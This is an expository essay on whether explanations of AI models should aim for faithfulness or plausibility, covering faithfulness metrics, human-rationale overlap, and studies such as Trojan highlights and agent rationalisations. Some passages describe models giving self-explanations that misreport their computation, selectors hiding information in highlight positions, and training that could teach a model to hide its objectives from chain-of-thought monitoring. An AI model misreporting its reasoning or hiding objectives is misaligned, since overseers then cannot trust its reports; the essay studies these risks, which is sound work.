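# Whether explanations of AI models should aim to be plausible

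## What faithfulness and plausibility mean, and how each is measured

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. Explanations are needed because most current models are neural networks, which compute their outputs from very large numbers of learned weights that no programmer chose and nobody can interpret just by reading them. An explanation is a text, a picture or a set of marked words that tells somebody why a model gave a particular output. Researchers judge explanations mainly by their faithfulness, which is how accurately they reflect the process by which the model reached its output, and their plausibility, which is how convincing they are to people.

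A model's explanation can be plausible but unfaithful even for a simple sum. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025). Using tools that follow activity inside the network, they found two computations running in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the answer and the other determines the last digit exactly; together they give 95. Yet when a user asks the model how it got 95, it describes the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1.

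The account with the parallel computations is odd because it isn't how teachers explain addition, but it is faithful as far as the tools can detect, and they capture only a fraction of the total computation. The account with the carried 1 is clear and familiar, and it describes a valid way to add, but it isn't what the model did. Anthropic suggests that the two accounts differ because the model may have learned to explain sums from text that people wrote, but had to learn to do sums directly, without such guidance.

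Researchers disagree about which qualities an explanation should have. Some hold that only faithfulness matters, and that a convincing but false explanation is dangerous because it can lead people to trust the model without good reason. Others reply that an explanation is always meant for someone, and that it fails if its audience cannot follow or accept it. Some of the disagreement arises because writers use "plausibility" to mean different things.

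### The two terms

The usual definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about natural language processing. It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". The paper also argues for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates a much larger computation, so it loses information, and anyone who looks for inputs where it diverges from what the model did will find some. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or group of inputs.

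Neither property guarantees the other. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) shows this with two extreme cases. A complete copy of the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful "explanation" that no reader would find plausible. An explanation that listed the features readers say they would rely on themselves would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

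Both properties also differ from the accuracy of the prediction. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) uses the well-known example of an image classifier that relies on snow in the background to tell huskies from wolves. An explanation that highlights the snow looks wrong because it ignores the animal, but it correctly describes how a bad classifier works. Implausible explanations are therefore hard to interpret, since inspection alone cannot show whether the fault lies in the model or the explanation. If an explanation attributes a model's verdict on a film review to "the" and "a" and ignores "awesome" and "great", Lyu and colleagues point out that the model may really rely on uninformative words, perhaps because of an accidental pattern in its training data, or it may reason sensibly and the explanation may misreport it.

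### Highlights, free text and chains of thought

Explanations of text models take three main forms. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, illustrates all three with one fact-checking case. The model checks a claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA against a passage that mentions Los Angeles County.

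A highlight marks the input words said to have mattered most, in this case perhaps "Rodney", "California" and "USA". Most highlighting methods score every word and keep the highest-scoring ones. Some delete words one at a time and record how much the output changes. LIME makes many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model that imitates the complex one on those copies. Others use the network's attention weights as the scores. These weights control how much each word contributes as the network processes the text.

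A free-text explanation gives reasons in ordinary sentences and may draw on facts outside the input, for instance that Los Angeles County has more inhabitants than any other county. A system can write the explanation before, after, or jointly with its answer. When a language model explains its own output, as Claude did with the carried 1, this is called a self-explanation.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Researchers introduced it primarily to make answers more accurate. People also read it as an explanation, which is justified only if the text is faithful.

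### Measuring faithfulness

Nobody has a true record of a model's reasoning to compare an explanation with, so the tests rely on indirect signs. For highlights, the standard pair of scores comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support the correct answer. Both scores use p, the probability that the model assigns to the answer it originally gave:

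comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the highlight)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(highlight only)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed. If those words drove the prediction, the drop should be large, so a higher score indicates a more faithful highlight. A negative score means that the model became more confident without them. Sufficiency is the drop in confidence when the model is given only the highlighted words. If they were enough to produce the prediction, the drop should be close to zero, so a lower score indicates a more faithful highlight, despite the metric's name (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022, *UNIREX*). For methods that score every word without choosing a fixed set, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words and average the results.

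These scores are imperfect proxies for faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question, and Lyu and colleagues warn that deleting words can leave nonsensical text, which may lower a model's confidence even if the deleted words were unimportant.

Free-text explanations need other tests, because an experimenter cannot delete them from the input. In a common test that Sun describes, the experimenter inserts a word into the input. If this changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the word. For a chain of thought, experimenters can alter the reasoning text and check whether the answer changes as it should.

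### Measuring plausibility

Researchers measure plausibility either by comparing the explanation with one from a human or by asking people what they think of it. The comparison needs a human rationale, meaning the words that a person marks as reasons for the correct answer. Precision is the share of the model's highlighted words that the person also marked, and recall is the share of the person's words that the highlight includes. The token F1 score combines them:

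F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It runs from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for identical selections.

In an invented example, a model reads the review "The acting in this film is superb, and its ending moving and quietly funny" and classifies it as positive with a confidence of 0.90. The highlight consists of "The", "in", "this" and "superb". Without these words the confidence falls to 0.30, and with only these words it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the highlight scores as faithful. A human annotator marks "acting", "superb", "moving", "quietly" and "funny". The two selections share only "superb", which gives a precision of 1/4, a recall of 1/5 and an F1 of about 0.22, so the highlight scores as implausible.

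Suppose a different method returned the annotator's five words as its explanation. Its F1 would be 1. But if the model's confidence were 0.80 without those words and 0.40 with only those words, comprehensiveness would be only 0.10 and sufficiency would be 0.50. A reader would probably prefer this highlight, even though it is much less faithful to the model.

An F1 score also needs to be compared with how closely people agree, because they do not all mark the same words. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority and found an average F1 of about 0.80 on film reviews, but only 0.62 on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. On such questions, a model's highlights could score well below 1 and still match a person's about as closely as another person's would.

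The benchmark's results include both kinds of score for real models, and the table gives two of the seven datasets. In e-SNLI, the model has to decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from or contradicts the other. Because these methods rank all the words, the score for matching human rationales measures how high the human-marked words rank.

| Dataset | Source of the word scores | Match with human rationales (higher = more plausible) | Comprehensiveness (higher = more faithful) | Sufficiency (lower = more faithful) |
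|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI | Random | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On film reviews, the words attention picks out are closer to the ones people pick, but the words LIME picks out matter more to the model. On e-SNLI, LIME scores higher on every measure. Across the whole benchmark, attention matches the human rationales better than LIME on five of the seven datasets, but LIME has higher comprehensiveness on all seven. A researcher who chose between the two methods by plausibility would therefore usually have picked the less faithful one, at least as measured by comprehensiveness, although the e-SNLI result shows that the two criteria need not conflict.

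Overlap is harder to use for free text, where two people can give the same reason in different words, but researchers still often compute how many words or phrases a generated explanation shares with a human-written one. The alternative is to ask people to rate, for example, how clear, coherent or helpful an explanation is, or how much sense a highlight makes as a reason for the label. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, treat human judgement as plausibility in the broad sense and overlap with annotations as a narrower, cheaper approximation of it. One problem with ratings is that explanations tuned to human preferences could carry cognitive biases, as Herman (2017) warned in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*.

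### Three meanings of plausibility

The word "plausibility" is used for three properties. An explanation is intelligible if its reader can understand it. It is humanlike if it gives the reasons a person would give. It is persuasive if it leads the reader to accept either the explanation itself or the model's answer.

Published definitions of plausibility often combine different qualities, such as being convincing, being understandable and matching human reasoning. Lyu and colleagues require a plausible explanation to be both understandable and convincing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation appears or how well it aligns with human reasoning. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives persuasiveness as another name for plausibility and counts understandability as part of it.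 Others separate understandability from plausibility more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg list readability as a separate quality, and Jin and colleagues argue that a plausible explanation is only one way of making a decision understandable.

The distinctions matter in practice because an explanation can have one of these properties without the others. The marked patch of snow is easy to follow, but a person would give a very different reason for calling an animal a wolf. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a layperson may find convincing, perhaps while following little of it, and a doctor may immediately see is flawed. They also note that hate speech annotators with different backgrounds and values give different reasons, and sometimes different labels, for the same text. An explanation can therefore closely match one person's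 reasons and fail to persuade another person.

The measures also do not correspond one-to-one with the three meanings. Token F1 measures only similarity to a human rationale. A rating can measure any of the three, depending on what the raters are asked to judge, so two studies that both report "plausibility" may have measured different things.

### How common the criterion has been

Nauta and colleagues reviewed work from twelve major AI conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method. About 58% of them evaluated the method quantitatively, and 22% ran a user study. Jin and colleagues report from the same review that 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation (37.6%) used plausibility as a criterion, making it the most common of the review's twelve criteria. They also cite a study in which eight of 25 machine learning practitioners (32%)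 chose an explanation method for its plausibility.

The count of 68 probably understates how much researchers relied on plausibility. A third of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that look reasonable, which is an informal test of plausibility. But the count is a poor guide to whether readers found the explanations convincing. Nauta and colleagues call plausibility "coherence", and the automated test of it that they found most often measures only how closely an explanation matches the one a researcher would expect from a dataset annotated by people.

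## The argument for judging explanations on faithfulness alone

Jacovi and Goldberg, whose opinion piece supplied the usual definitions, make the best-known case for judging explanations on faithfulness alone. They describe a judge who receives a model's prediction of whether an offender will commit another crime, with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model reasoned. They write that a convincing but false explanation may then be "the worst-case scenario", because whether the explanation is faithful has legal consequences.

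Suppose the explanation lists the offender's earlier convictions, but the model relied mainly on a postcode. A judge who would refuse to hold a postcode against anyone now unknowingly holds one against the offender, and the defence lawyer argues about convictions that made little difference to the prediction. An odd-looking false explanation would do less harm, because the judge would probably ignore it. The harm also depends on what the judge takes the explanation to be. If the court had labelled it as a list of arguments for the prediction, and warned that it might have nothing to do with the model's reasoning, the judge could have weighed it like any other argument.

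Jacovi and Goldberg hold researchers partly responsible for this risk. Many papers did not make clear whether a new method aimed at faithful or plausible explanations, and some confused the two. One common design adds a component that learns to write explanations by imitating human-written ones. This training makes its output plausible but does not guarantee that the output matches the model's decision process. Users who do not know how the system works cannot tell whether it does, and even experts tend to trust explanations too much.

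### Why people cannot judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines for evaluating faithfulness mostly concern evidence that researchers should stop using. The central rule is to leave out people's opinions of how good an explanation is. Anyone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need it. Everyone else can only compare the explanation with their own idea of how to do the task, which measures plausibility. For the same reason, annotators cannot write down a model's true reasons for researchers to use as training data or an answer key.

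The rule still allows people to play other roles. In a test called forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and try to predict what the model decided. Their predictions are right or wrong regardless of what they think of the explanation. Readers can also catch some false explanations unaided. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct value of 13 to work out the perimeter. Anyone who follows the steps can see that they did not produce the answer. But an explanation without such a slip may still be unfaithful.

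The guidelines also rule out comparing explanations with labels that people provide. An explanation method should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, but a human rationale only records why the right answer is right. Even when the model is right, it may have used different clues than a person would. Scoring explanations against what a person would have marked rewards methods for showing what the model should have done.

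Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, demonstrated the problem with a simple model that recognises handwritten digits by adding up weighted pixel values. They could therefore calculate exactly how much each pixel contributes to the score for each digit. They evaluated these exact contributions as explanations with the Pointing Game, a popular test that counts how often the most important pixel lies inside a box drawn around the object. The explanations scored 100%. Wang and Wang then changed the weights so that a pixel in the top left corner contributed most to every digit's score. This raised all the scores equally, so the model gave the same answers and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The explanations were still exact, but their Pointing Game score fell to 0%.

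The example is somewhat artificial. The corner pixel adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't explain why the model chose a 7 over a 1, and a user might fairly complain about an explanation that ranks it first. But the test penalised the explanation only for pointing outside the box, as it would any other explanation that did so, and it would give a high score to a program that traced the outlines of objects without using the model.

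In another experiment, Wang and Wang altered photographs, in ways invisible to people, until untrained neural networks classified them correctly. One network's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 99.96%. A standard method for mapping the image regions that matter to a network picked out the objects for a trained network but not for an untrained one. The strange maps may well have been accurate, since an untrained network has not learned to recognise objects, but a viewer would conclude that the method had failed. A plausibility score is reliable when a model works sensibly, because a faithful explanation then looks sensible too, but it is misleading when the model relies on something strange, which is when a faithful explanation would be most useful.

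Another of Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines is that when developers describe a model as interpretable by design, this claim should be tested like any other. For example, researchers had long read attention weights as a built-in explanation before later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

### Better decisions with a false explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to argue that an explanation can improve people's decisions without telling them anything true about the model, so measuring decisions instead of opinions does not show whether the explanation is faithful. In the experiment, a system marks words in a text, supposedly to show what the model relied on. When the model's answer is right, the system marks random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it marks random punctuation. The marks are unrelated to the model's reasoning, but users find marked content words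 more convincing than marked punctuation, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions.

Suppose that the model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and that content words are marked in exactly those 80. The user accepts the model's answer whenever content words are marked, and otherwise decides alone, with a 70% chance of being right. The user then accepts the 80 right answers and on average gets 14 of the other 20 cases right, for a total of 94. That is more than the model's 80 or the 70 that the user would average alone. The next table adds two cases in which the marks are a less reliable sign of error.

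| When the system marks punctuation | Right answers the user accepts | Cases the user decides alone | Expected correct among those | Expected total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong answers, no right ones | 80 | 20 | 14 | 94 |
| 70% of wrong answers, 10% of right ones | 72 | 22 | 15.4 | 87.4 |
| 25% of wrong answers, 20% of right ones | 64 | 21 | 14.7 | 78.7 |

The user improves because the marks happen to carry information about whether the answer is right. A green or red light would work just as well. Jacovi and Goldberg write that any degree of correlation between plausibility and the model's performance will improve the user's results, but this is slightly too strong. In the bottom row the marks correlate with errors, yet the user does worse than by accepting every answer, because the model is still right in 16 of the 21 cases that look suspicious. The marks help a user like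 this one only if they pick out cases in which the model is less reliable than the user. Jacovi and Goldberg's main point, that a rise in user performance is not evidence of faithfulness, still holds.

The marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment are a false explanation, but they help a user decide whether to accept an answer. Someone could take this as an argument for plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg accept that user performance is an important measure of usefulness for some purposes. But the marks help only with that decision. A developer trying to fix the model would investigate words that had no effect on it, and a person disputing the decision would argue about the same words.

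### The argument from incentives

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) adds an ethical argument to the reasoning about measurement. It draws on Miller's survey of how people explain things to one another. People use explanations to learn, to check that somebody else has understood, to teach, to assign blame, and to justify themselves or persuade others. Persuasion is a goal of the person giving the explanation, which the person who asked for it may not share.

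Applied to AI, the argument is that users ask for an explanation to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it is right, even if it is. A system designed to give plausible explanations therefore serves a different goal from its users'. The conflict matters most when the model is wrong. An explanation that shows how the model went wrong lets the user see an innocent mistake, but Jacovi and Goldberg compare one that makes the wrong answer look right to an "intentional lie". They conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue. In their view, the system should help users follow the model's steps and let them decide whether those steps are plausible.

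The word "lie" can be challenged, since a program that imitates human explanations need not intend anything. The developers' intentions are what matter, and they may only have wanted the explanations to read well. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, separates intentional from unintentional deception and traces deceptive explanations to malice, technical limits, users' cognitive biases and organisations' priorities. The distinction doesn't help a user who acts on a false explanation, but it affects who is to blame and how to prevent a recurrence. Deliberate concealment is the clearest wrong, and Nauta and colleagues cite an earlier paper that calls it unethical to optimise an explanation to hide a model's undesirable attributes.

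The premise that users do not want to be persuaded is also too general. A doctor who asks why a system suggests a diagnosis may want to know how the system works, but may equally want medical reasons for accepting or rejecting the diagnosis, and good reasons ought to persuade. The doctor has cause to fear an explanation that would be just as persuasive if the diagnosis were wrong. In the punctuation example, plausibility varied with accuracy and so helped the user. Users lose that signal when a system always produces a convincing case. The argument from incentives is therefore strongest against training explanations to persuade regardless of whether the answer is right.

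The argument has much less force against intelligibility. Users must be able to follow the model's steps to judge them, so the argument itself requires explanations to be intelligible. Jacovi and Goldberg also don't think that faithfulness is enough, and the same paper describes highlights that are faithful by the usual definition but useless to the reader. The argument's force against likeness to human reasons is intermediate. This likeness is harmless when the model reasons as a person would, but training for it can lead a highlighter to select words that people find acceptable and that conceal what it relied on.

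### Whether plausibility has any value

These arguments show that plausibility does not measure faithfulness, but plausibility may still have value. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the two criteria as useful for different purposes and object to using one as a substitute for the other.

Wang and Wang take a similar position in response to the practice of scoring explanations by how sensible they look. They advise researchers not to use plausibility as the only measure, and not to deliberately avoid implausible explanations, because those may be the ones that reveal a fault in the model. They still want developers to consider both plausibility and faithfulness, but to evaluate them separately and put faithfulness first.

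Herman, whose 2017 paper distinguished "descriptive" from "persuasive" explanations, suggested that developers first produce the most faithful explanation a given format allows, and only then adapt it to the audience. For example, a program might imitate a complex model with a decision tree 40 levels deep, which no reader could take in, and then cut the tree to 10 levels. The developer can measure how closely each tree matches the model, and so knows how much faithfulness was lost in simplifying. If people's preferences shape the process from the start, that loss is hidden. Herman also feared that the problem would grow over time, because methods that appeal to users would do better in user studies, get published more easily and be imitated in later work.

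*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) concludes that faithfulness is separate from plausibility and cannot be inferred from it. The paper tested whether the two improve together in experiments on training methods that use explanations to steer models away from misleading shortcuts. Two of the methods could improve a measure of faithfulness, but less consistently than they improved plausibility. Another could make models more robust when the shortcut changed while making their explanations less faithful.

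An unfaithful explanation can still have some value as an argument. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, but explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is false as an account of the model, but a doctor can use it to check the diagnosis. They warn that it may also lead the doctor to trust the model too much, and could hide systematic errors that would show up only in the model's actual computation. A model that copies from similar cases may fail on an unusual patient, and the doctor couldn't learn this from the textbook explanation.

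### Whether strict faithfulness is attainable

A criterion is of little use if nothing can meet it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness depend on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

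Critics can use each assumption to reject an explanation method. They can look for two models that make identical predictions but receive different explanations, or for a tiny change to the input that alters the explanation but not the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse the assumptions. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", so they wanted a graded standard.

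The assumptions fit large language models especially badly, according to Herrewijnen and colleagues. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. Removing a comma can change its answer, although a person would think the two prompts mean the same thing. A model may still predict a sentiment after an experimenter deletes every word that expresses one, because it can use what it learned in training.

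The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that explanations of opaque models are inexact and so "must be wrong", and that people should therefore stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists routinely use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions such as a frictionless surface. On this view, an explanation can depart from the model's exact workings without being deceptive, and the task is to tell acceptable departures from deceptive ones. Barez and colleagues similarly require a chain of thought to include the causes that mattered and relate them correctly, but not to list every internal computation.

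Disagreement between the tests is a harder problem, because even a graded standard needs an agreed way to measure faithfulness. Wang and Wang found that blanking out random pixels initially lowered an image classifier's scores faster than blanking out the pixels that an established explanation method called important. Taken at face value, this result means that random choice was the more faithful explanation. It probably occurred because scattered blank pixels make an image look unlike anything in the training data. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third common measure can each contradict the others about which of two explanations is more faithful.

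A short film review shows how sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree: "It is never boring and not bad." Suppose a model classifies the review as positive, and either phrase alone would be enough for that prediction. One highlight marks "never boring". These words support the prediction on their own, so the highlight scores well on sufficiency. But deleting them leaves "not bad", so the prediction survives and the highlight scores poorly on comprehensiveness. Another highlight marks "never" and "not". Deleting those words leaves "It is boring and bad", which reverses the prediction, but on their own they express no opinion of the film. This highlight scores well on comprehensiveness and poorly on sufficiency. The two measures test different things about the model, and neither is obviously the wrong test.

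Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is "incompletely specified". Evaluators have to decide what an explanation implies about the model, which input changes would test this, and how to combine the results, and they should justify these choices for their setting. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers one way to make the choices explicit. It calls an explanation faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance. The changes must also be of a kind that appeared in the model's training, which addresses the problem with the blank pixels.

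Such definitions tie faithfulness to particular tests, so calling an explanation "faithful" means little without naming the test. Wang and Wang go further and advise researchers not to claim that explanations of deep neural networks are faithful until someone finds a way to verify this. These problems don't justify using plausibility instead. A poor measure of faithfulness may still detect some false explanations, whereas a plausibility score can rise because a false explanation has become more convincing.

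### The strict view in 2026

Few researchers now hold that faithfulness is the only quality an explanation needs. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* rejects plausibility as a criterion most explicitly, arguing partly from theorems about how accurately people and models decide together. More commonly, researchers hold that any text presented as an account of what a model did must be faithful, and that plausibility is no evidence of faithfulness.

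Barez and colleagues apply this position to chains of thought. They would keep using them for communication and for monitoring models, but would not accept them as explanations without further checks. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods. In 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning text being a true account of the model's computation. The share was higher in medical AI, at 14 of 35 papers.

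They also answer the objection that this standard is unfair because people often misdescribe their own reasons. They reply that in critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas researchers often use chains of thought without checking them this way. Training can also, deliberately or by accident, teach a model to hide its objectives, which is not how people normally learn to explain themselves. Finally, researchers are free to inspect a model's internal activity, while inspecting a person's thoughts is subject to legal and moral limits. This last reason depends on technical progress, because the available tools require a lot of resources and do not scale well to the largest models.

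Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a similar criticism of an Anthropic tool that describes a model's internal states in English. One copy of the model turns a state, which is a long list of numbers, into a description. Another copy tries to recover the numbers from the description, and the closer its numbers are to the originals, the better the description scores. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify a state without correctly explaining what it does. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning the words may be enough to recover the numbers, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

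People who would judge explanations on faithfulness alone prefer tests that intervene in the model. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. They replaced it with one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If they had misunderstood the feature, the swap would probably have failed. Such tests take a lot of work for each prompt. The tool's descriptions are attractive because they take less work, but its developers advise users to treat them as hypotheses and check them by other means.

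The same reasoning has spread to neighbouring subjects. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) considers language models that researchers use to explain people's choices. Such a system could predict a choice correctly and give a psychologically convincing story for it without having identified the cause. Wang would credit the system with predicting decisions and generating rationales, but not with explaining decisions until a test can tell the proposed cause from a merely convincing story. In medicine, *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction and breaks written explanations into separate claims for checking, so that a text is not accepted as a whole because it is fluent.

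Herrewijnen and colleagues share the core of the strict view, since they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But they point out that a faithful explanation may be too technical to help its reader decide anything.

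## The argument that explanations must also communicate

An explanation can meet the usual definition of faithfulness and still give its reader a false idea of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg showed this by examining systems in which a selector reads the whole text and highlights some words, and a predictor sees only those words and gives the answer. Researchers generally accept such highlights as faithful because the predictor has no other input.

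The predictor may not have relied on what the highlighted words mean, although a person who looks at the highlight will assume that it did. Suppose the selector has in effect already classified a film review, and marks words near the beginning if the review is positive and near the end if it is negative. The predictor can then get the answer from the position of the marks alone. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, because it carries information in a form that its reader does not expect. Marking commas for one answer and full stops for another would work equally well. Such a code can arise without anyone designing it, because training rewards the selector and predictor for reaching the right answer together, and a code is one way to do that.

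To test whether existing systems allow this, they trained a separate network to predict a system's answers from the pattern of marked and unmarked positions, without the words. On IMDB, a set of film reviews where chance is 50%, the network correctly predicted 69.1% of one method's answers and 54.2% of another's. On a news dataset where chance is 25%, it correctly predicted 41.4%, 42.4% and 35.4% of the answers for three methods. For one method on one other dataset, it did no better than chance.

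The test shows that the patterns contain information about the answers, but not that the predictors used it. Even a selector with no hidden code leaves patterns. For example, if disappointed reviewers usually give their verdict in the last line, a selector that looks for verdicts will mark the last line of negative reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that nothing guarantees that the predictor ignores the pattern. A more direct test would put different words in the marked positions and check whether the answer changes.

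Trojan highlights often look odd, but requiring highlights to be plausible as well would not be enough to stop them from misleading readers, as another of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples shows. A reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but its training also rewards it for marking words that people would mark, and people avoid giving a country as their reason. It marks "disappointed", and the predictor classifies the review as negative. This highlight is plausible, and it is faithful in the usual sense, since "disappointed" is all that the predictor saw. But a reader would think that the system had given too much weight to a mild complaint, when the classification was actually due to the word "Iran".

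Jacovi and Goldberg therefore add a different requirement, which they call alignment with human expectations. The system must work the way people will assume it does when they see the explanation. Someone may take a highlight for a summary on which the system based its answer, or for evidence supporting an answer it had already reached. A system with a selector and a predictor does not guarantee that either interpretation is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg propose a system that answers from the full text, selects some words, and then checks that those words alone produce the same answer. Its highlights are evidence for the answer, though not a complete list of what influenced it.

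Goldberg, Jacovi and their co-authors later argued that an explanation succeeds if the reader's idea of the model does not conflict with what the model does in other cases (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022, *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*). On this account faithfulness is "useful but not necessary", because it is only one way to give the reader a coherent idea. This standard is still very different from plausibility, because a reader may find an explanation entirely convincing and then see the model do something that contradicts it. Its weakness is that it depends on how hard anyone looks for contradictions. A reader who never sees another review that mentions Iran will keep a coherent but false idea of the film-review system.

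### Explaining a machine's action as a person would

The fullest case for plausible explanations comes from research on agents, programs that choose actions, such as moves in a game or the movements of a robot. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) starts from how people explain their own actions. People are not always conscious of their reasons, but when pressed they come up with a plausible one on the spot, and listeners accept it as giving some insight into the speaker's mind. The paper proposes that machines explain their actions in the same way, "as if a human had performed the behavior". Such an explanation "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process", but it must give some insight into what the agent is doing.

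A literal explanation of an agent's move would often be useless to a layperson. Many agents learn by trial and error to estimate how much future reward each possible move will bring in a given situation. These estimates are called Q-values. The literal reason for a move may be that it had the highest Q-value, which means little to somebody on a search-and-rescue mission who wants to know why their robot has turned back. Ehsan and colleagues expected explanations in everyday language to be easier for non-experts to follow and to make them more confident in the machine and more willing to use it. They also expected such explanations to be quick enough for people and machines working together in real time. They accepted that some situations would call for more accurate explanations as well.

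They tried the idea on Frogger, an arcade game in which the player guides a frog through traffic and across a river on floating logs. Twelve people played while thinking aloud, which produced 225 moves with explanations. The researchers turned these into rules for generating similar sentences, and trained a neural network of the kind then used for machine translation to convert a game situation and a move into an explanation. On three versions of the game, between 69% and 80% of the network's sentences matched the rule for the situation. Always using the most common rule would have scored between 17% and 20%. This accuracy measures only whether a sentence suits the situation as a player would describe it, not whether it reflects how an agent chose the move.

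In a user study, fifty-three adults then imagined that they were sheltering in a dome and depended on robots to fetch their food across dangerous ground. Participants watched videos of three robots that behaved identically but spoke differently. One gave explanations generated by the network, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third recited numbers. Each robot succeeded in one video and failed in another. Participants ranked the robots by their satisfaction with what each one said. The explaining robot received the most first places, the announcing robot the most second places and the numerical robot the most third places, and all differences were statistically significant. One participant said that the explaining robot "felt like a friend", while another complained that it talked too much.

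Two years later, *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the artificial sentences with real ones and dropped the word "rationalization", partly because it suggests making excuses. Sixty people played a version of Frogger that paused after each move so that they could explain it aloud, and the researchers trained two versions of a network on more than 2,000 of these explanations. The "focused-view" network received only a 7 × 7 window of squares around the frog and produced short sentences about the next step. The "complete-view" network received the whole board. For example, when the frog moved right, the focused-view network produced a sentence about the cars to the left and in front, while the complete-view network produced one explaining that a central position left more time to react to a car from either side.

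In the first of two experiments, 128 people watched five moves and rated three explanations of each. One came from a network, one was a human explanation that three researchers had chosen as the best, and one was a human explanation drawn at random. Half the participants saw sentences from the focused-view network and half saw sentences from the complete-view network. They rated on a five-point scale whether each explanation gave them confidence in the character's ability, looked human, adequately justified the move, and helped them understand the agent's behavior. Both networks scored higher than the random explanations on all four measures, and the best human explanations scored higher still. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the random explanations were easy to beat, since most of them described some other situation.

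Another 65 people compared the two networks directly. The complete-view explanations gave 48 of them more confidence in the agent, and the focused-view ones 15. Most also said they would want complete-view explanations from a companion robot that had just made a mistake (46 to 17) or had done something unexpected but not wrong (45 to 18). They liked the detail and the signs of planning ahead, and many accepted clumsy grammar to get them.

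### What the participants could not have known

These studies show that people like explanations of this kind, but not that the explanations taught them anything true about the agent. No participant had to predict the agent's next move, say when it would fail, or tell a sound explanation from a wrong one. Even the statement about understanding measured only whether people felt they understood. Some participants said they had asked themselves whether they would have given the same reasons for the move, so they were partly rating how closely the explanations matched their own thinking.

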